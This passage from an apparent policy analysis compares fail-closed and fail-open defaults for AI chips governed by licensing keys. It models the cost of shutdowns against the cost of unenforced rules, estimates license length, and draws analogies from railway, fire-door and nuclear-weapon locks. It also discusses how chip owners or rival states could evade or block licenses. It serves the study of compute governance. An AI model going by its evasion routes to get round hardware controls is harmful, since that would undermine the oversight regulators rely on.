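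The law could plan for the agency's abolition by transferring its keys to a named successor, such as another agency. This is simple, but the same political change could abolish both agencies. The law could instead transfer the keys to a court or an auditor with authority only to extend existing licenses, which would keep honest owners' chips running while the legislature decided what to do. Or it could require the custodians to sign a final update that removed the restrictions and then destroy the keys. That would suit a legislature that wanted to end licensing, but it would also give opponents of the rules a strong reason to lobby for abolishing the agency.

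If a chipmaker holds the governance keys, the main danger is that it goes bankrupt. The keys could be among its most valuable assets, because owners of fail-closed chips would pay a great deal for signatures. Unless the law prevented it, creditors might sell the keys to a buyer who charged as much as owners could afford, or to a competitor that would profit from letting the old chips stop working. A license condition that transferred the keys to the government on the day the company became insolvent would prevent the sale, but a foreign owner might trust that government less than it trusted the competitor.

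## Comparing the cost of a shutdown with the cost of unenforced rules

If a regulator can't sign anything for twelve days and every governed chip has five days of authorization left, the chips will spend the remaining week either idle or running without valid authorization. The better default depends on how much harm each outcome would do and how often it would happen.

### A simple model

Six quantities are enough to compare the two defaults:

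- λ is the number of outages per year.
- T is the length of an outage in days.
- g is the grace period in days.
- D is the average number of days per outage that remain after the grace period ends. An outage shorter than g counts as zero.
- S is the daily cost of stopped chips.
- H is the expected daily harm from unenforced rules, meaning the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do.

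The expected yearly cost is λ × D × S if the chips fail closed (shut down) and λ × D × H if they fail open (keep running without enforcing the rules). Here λ is the expected number of key outages per year, D is the average length of an outage in hours, and S and H are the hourly costs of a shutdown and of unenforced rules.

With one twelve-day outage every ten years and a five-day grace period, λ is 0.1 and D is 7, so the chips spend an average of 0.7 days a year past their grace period. That 0.7 appears in both formulas and cancels out. If outages are equally frequent and equally long under both defaults, the better default is the one with the lower daily cost, however often keys become unavailable. The outage rate still determines how much money is at stake, and therefore how much to spend on backups.

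H is lower if only the ruleset fails open, because it then includes only the harm that newer rules would have prevented.

A baseline ruleset causes some of the disruption of a full shutdown and allows some of the harm of unenforced rules. Suppose it causes a fifth of the disruption and allows three-tenths of the harm. If a shutdown and unenforced rules would be equally harmful, the baseline is half as harmful as either. But if unenforced rules would be ten times as harmful as a shutdown, the baseline is 3.2 times as harmful as a shutdown.

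### What 100,000 stopped accelerators cost

Rental prices give a first estimate of S. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the implied price of Nvidia's B200 was $9.52 per chip-hour on November 28. For 100,000 chips, that is

100,000 × 24 × $9.52, or about $22.8 million a day.

Older chips are much cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for the H100, one from transactions and one from advertisements.

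| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour | 100,000 chips for one day |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | $6.6 million |
| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | $8.5 million |
| B200, implied price | $9.52 | $22.8 million |
| B300, implied price | $10.85 | $26.0 million |

The B200 figure is uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which describes an index of average prices across many cloud providers, lists the B200 at $3.68 for April 2026. Either rents rose very fast over the summer or the two measures aren't comparable.

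At $22.8 million a day, an expected 0.7 stopped days a year would cost about $16 million, or 0.2 percent of the roughly $8.3 billion the chips would earn in annual rent. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that governance hardware could add 1 to 2 percent to costs before becoming a significant burden in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. Two percent of a year is about a week, so an owner who would tolerate that overhead could, on average, tolerate a week-long shutdown every year.

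Permanent losses look worse than temporary outages. If someone destroyed every copy of a key wired into the circuit, 100,000 B200s would lose three more years of work, worth $25 billion at the November price. Even if the chance of this were only one in a thousand each year, the expected cost would be $25 million a year. These estimates are probably too high, because chips get cheaper to rent as they age. SemiAnalysis' H100 index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

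Rent can overstate S, because a stopped chip uses little electricity and some work can wait. It can also understate S if owners of stopped chips try to rent others and supply is short. SemiAnalysis lists some types of H100 rental as sold out from February to April 2026, and the price of ungoverned chips would presumably jump if every governed chip stopped at once.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, plunged. Token prices fell because of cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An estimate of S based on rent would have risen that year, while one based on the price of a fixed amount of AI output would have fallen. Neither estimate measures what customers lose when a service they rely on disappears.

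### How far essential services depend on AI chips

A hospital's dependence on AI is hard to judge from its spending. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, most of them for medical imaging. But many of these devices run on hardware in the hospital or inside the scanner. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips, so much of this equipment might keep working if a governance key were lost.

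Weather forecasting has a fallback too. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular operation alongside its conventional physics-based model, which forecasters could use if the AI model stopped. A single GPU can produce a forecast with the AI model in minutes, so a baseline that allowed small clusters would be enough to keep it running.

The public has already experienced a small version of an AI chip shutdown. OpenAI says that on June 10, 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of its GPU servers from the network. ChatGPT returned errors to many users for hours. They could try a competitor, which they couldn't have done if a lost governance key had stopped every company's chips.

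In October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's data-center regions disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites around the world. The fault had nothing to do with AI chips, and a governance key would not have affected most of the machines involved. But if banks and governments come to rely on AI as they now rely on cloud computing, a key outage could do similar damage and last much longer.

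These examples suggest that S was still moderate in 2025 for services that had kept an older way of working. Phillips reports that AI use surged in 2026 even as spending growth slowed, so S has probably grown since. It would grow faster if organizations dismissed the staff or scrapped the software that could take over in a shutdown. But an economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that businesses can get a lot done with fairly cheap models, and some of those models could run on older chips that need no license.

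### The harm from unenforced rules

There is no agreed estimate of H, which depends on what the rules prohibit, who would break them, and how dangerous the result would be. The best anyone can do is ask how large H would have to be to justify stopping the chips.

For the B200 fleet, H has to exceed $22.8 million a day. The table shows the daily chance of disaster at which H would reach this figure.

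| Damage from the disaster | Daily chance at which stopping becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 44 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 4,400 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 440,000 |

Stopping 100,000 chips over a lost key is hard to justify if the worst that could happen while the rules are unenforced is an expensive cyberattack, but even a tiny daily chance of a catastrophe on the scale of a world war is enough to justify a shutdown.

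Aarne and Petrie assume at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled AI race, but they don't give a period. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's economic output, the expected harm from the whole race is about $2.7 billion a day. The choice of default depends on how much of that harm would come from the chips whose rules had lapsed.

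| Share of the risk due to these 100,000 chips | H per day | Cheaper default for B200s (S = $22.8 million) | Cheaper default for H100s (S = $6.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.7 million | Keep running | Keep running |
| 1% | $27 million | Stop, narrowly | Stop |
| 10% | $274 million | Stop | Stop |

So the answer changes somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percent, and no one can measure the share that precisely. Cutting the assumed chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent would divide every value of H by ten. Counting deaths and lost future generations, as well as lost output, could multiply H by far more than ten. The 10 percent figure describes a race with no coordination. Some of that risk would presumably remain with the rules in force, so using the full 10 percent makes stopping look better than it should.

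Anyone confident about the right default is therefore relying mostly on their view of H. That isn't unreasonable, but more data on lost keys won't settle the disagreement.

H also depends on who owns the chips. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. One company with 100,000 chips could do far more in a week without enforced rules than 1,000 hospitals with 100 chips each, even though the rental value is the same. Using the same H for both groups would be a mistake, because the hospitals' chips would stop on account of what a frontier developer might do.

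The model also treats every day of an outage as equally harmful, which probably isn't true. With 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about a day and a half, but one of 10<sup>26</sup> takes about two weeks. If only the larger run is dangerous, the first week without rules does little harm as long as enforcement then resumes. This suggests letting chips run for a while before stopping them, which amounts to a fail-closed chip with a longer grace period.

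### When the default changes the outage rate

So far, the comparison has used the same outages for both defaults. In practice, the choice of default would affect who has a reason to cause an outage. Owners of fail-open chips would have a reason to avoid receiving licenses, while rival states would have a reason to block licenses from reaching fail-closed chips.

The comparison then needs separate rates and lengths. Using *c* for fail-closed and *o* for fail-open, stopping is cheaper when

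λ<sub>c</sub> × D<sub>c</sub> × S < λ<sub>o</sub> × D<sub>o</sub> × H.

If chips fail open, accidents still leave the rules unenforced across the fleet for 0.7 days a year. If the owners of 1 percent of the chips also discard their licenses all year, that adds 1 percent of 365 days, or 3.65 days, bringing the total to the equivalent of about 4.3 days of unenforced rules for the whole fleet.

On the fail-closed side, suppose one deadlock every twenty years stops signatures for 90 days. With a five-day grace period, that adds (90 − 5) / 20, or 4.25 days a year, bringing the total to 4.95 days. With these invented figures, the two kinds of abuse nearly balance, and stopping is the better choice if S is less than about 0.9 times H.

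But if a majority of approvers can shorten a deadlock by extending the current rules before the grace period ends, the fail-closed total drops back to 0.7 days, and stopping is the better option unless S is more than six times H. No comparable fix exists for licenses that fail open, because owners discard them on their own premises. The owners who do this are also the most likely to do something dangerous, so an average H for the whole fleet understates the harm.

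This reverses if only the ruleset fails open, because the benefit of dodging an update depends on how much stricter the new rules are. If the rules rarely change, few owners would bother to dodge updates.

### How long should a license last?

A longer license, like a larger stock of spare ones, protects honest owners but delays a halt. To see how quickly the protection improves, suppose outages last five days on average and are equally likely to end on any given day, however long they have already lasted. Recovery times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that an outage lasts more than g days is

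e<sup>−g/5</sup>.

For a 7-day license this is e<sup>−1.4</sup>, or about 25 percent. For a 30-day license it is e<sup>−6</sup>, or about 0.25 percent. The longer license prevents 99 in 100 of the shutdowns that the shorter one would allow, but a decision to halt may take up to 30 days to have its full effect.

These percentages assume that each chip holds a full license when the outage begins. If owners renew only at the last moment, chips will have half their license left on average, and 54 percent of those with 7-day licenses would stop at some point during an average outage. Owners can avoid this by renewing every day. With daily renewal, however, a halt would take nearly seven days to take effect on any chip, whereas with last-minute renewal half the chips would stop within three and a half days.

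In Petrie's embedded design, some types of block have daily licenses and others have monthly ones. The monthly blocks rely on a store of secret bits, and each license reveals some of them, so issuing fewer licenses makes the store last longer. If a chip mixed the two types, the monthly licenses would give honest owners no extra time, because the chip would fail as soon as its daily licenses expired.

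The exponential assumption suits a repair, where engineers try one thing after another until something works, but not a political deadlock. Governments that haven't settled an argument in a month may be further from agreement than when they started. The accidents described earlier are a poor guide to deadlocks, since most of them were over within days.

A long-tailed distribution may fit better. One with the same five-day average gives a chance of

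(1 + g / 2.5)<sup>−1.5</sup>

that an outage lasts more than g days. Half of all outages end within a day and a half, but a few last for months. The table compares the two.

| License length and longest halt delay | Chance an outage is longer (exponential) | Chance an outage is longer (long-tailed) | Average days stopped per outage (exponential) | Average days stopped per outage (long-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
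| 1 day | 82% | 60% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 7 days | 25% | 14% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 30 days | 0.25% | 2.1% | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 90 days | Almost zero | 0.4% | Almost zero | 0.8 |

Lengthening the license from 7 days to 30 nearly eliminates stopped days in the exponential case. In the long-tailed case it removes less than half of them, and even a 90-day license leaves chips stopped for most of a day per outage on average. The difference arises because the longer a long-tailed outage has lasted, the longer it is expected to continue. Under this formula, an outage that has already lasted 30 days will last another 65 on average, compared with another 5 in the exponential case.

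To choose a length, a designer also has to put a price on delaying a halt. Let q be the number of halts regulators order per year, and K the daily harm while chips keep running after such an order. K is probably much larger than H, since regulators would order a halt only after finding a serious danger. One more day of license saves a day of stopped chips in every outage that outlasts the license. It also adds a day to every halt. The best length is the one at which these balance:

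λ × S × (chance that an outage outlasts the license) = q × K.

With an outage every ten years, a halt once a century, and S at $22.8 million, the best lengths are as follows.

| Daily harm after a halt order, K | Best license length (exponential) | Best license length (long-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 27 days | 91 days |
| $10 million | 16 days | 18 days |
| $100 million | 4 days | 2 days |
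| $1 billion | As short as possible | As short as possible |

Long-tailed outages justify longer licenses when delaying a halt costs little, but shorter ones when the delay costs $100 million a day. At that price, covering the months-long outages would delay a halt far too much, and a two-day license already covers more than half of all outages. A backup signer or a lifetime extension would handle the months-long outages better, since it can keep chips running through a deadlock without giving every owner months of permission in advance.

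The value of K matters even more than the shape of the tail. Regulators who think a dangerous discovery would leave them only hours to respond can't accept even a one-week license. If regulators expect danger to build over months, as new training runs finish, a two-week delay is easier to defend.

### How engineers choose a safe state

Railway engineers mostly chose to stop the trains when signalling equipment fails. In a traditional track circuit, a small current runs through the rails and powers a relay that lets the signal show green. When a train enters that stretch of track, its wheels divert the current, the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken rail or a dead battery also turns the signal red.

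In the model, a stopped train has a low S and a collision has a very high H. S is low partly because the railway has a procedure for getting trains moving again. If a signal is stuck on red, the signaller can authorize the driver to pass it slowly, ready to stop. A chip that failed closed but accepted a restricted license from a backup signer would work similarly.

Failing closed protects against only some faults. In 1988, a loose wire near Clapham Junction in London fed current to a relay that should have lost power, so a signal didn't turn red behind a stationary train. The resulting crash killed 35 people. A governed chip could have a similar fault, such as a bug that accepts an invalid license, and no choice of default would prevent it.

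By contrast, building codes generally require electrically locked doors on escape routes to unlock when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds, because people trapped in a fire could die. A shoplifter can exploit this by setting off the alarm, but shops accept that risk because stolen goods matter much less than lives, and because staff or the police may still catch the thief. The same design would be a bad choice for a frontier developer's chips if H is high and nobody can recover a dangerous model once it has leaked.

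Some doors reduce the conflict by treating entry and exit separately. A "fail-secure" lock stays locked from the outside when the power goes out, but people inside can still leave by turning the handle. Separate defaults for research and deployment follow the same idea, though distinguishing research from deployment on a chip is far harder than distinguishing entry from exit at a door.

Nuclear weapons must always work when their use is authorized and never work otherwise. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting weapons in Europe with coded locks called permissive action links. These locks fail closed, so an allied soldier or a thief who seized a weapon couldn't set it off without the code. To ensure that it can still use its weapons when authorized, the United States relies on having many of them and several ways to send an order, including airborne command posts that could take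 over if an attack destroyed those on the ground.

Britain, which normally has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, chose instead to give its crews the ability to launch without a code from London. Each submarine carries a sealed "letter of last resort" in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A coded lock would protect better against a rogue crew, but the loss of London could then disable the whole deterrent.

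An owner with licenses available from several governments, or with spare ungoverned chips, is closer to the American position and can tolerate a fail-closed lock. A service that depends on one key, with no substitute, is closer to the British position. But it can't safely use the British solution, which relies on the navy trusting the officers who control the weapon. Licensing exists because regulators can't trust everyone who controls a large number of chips.
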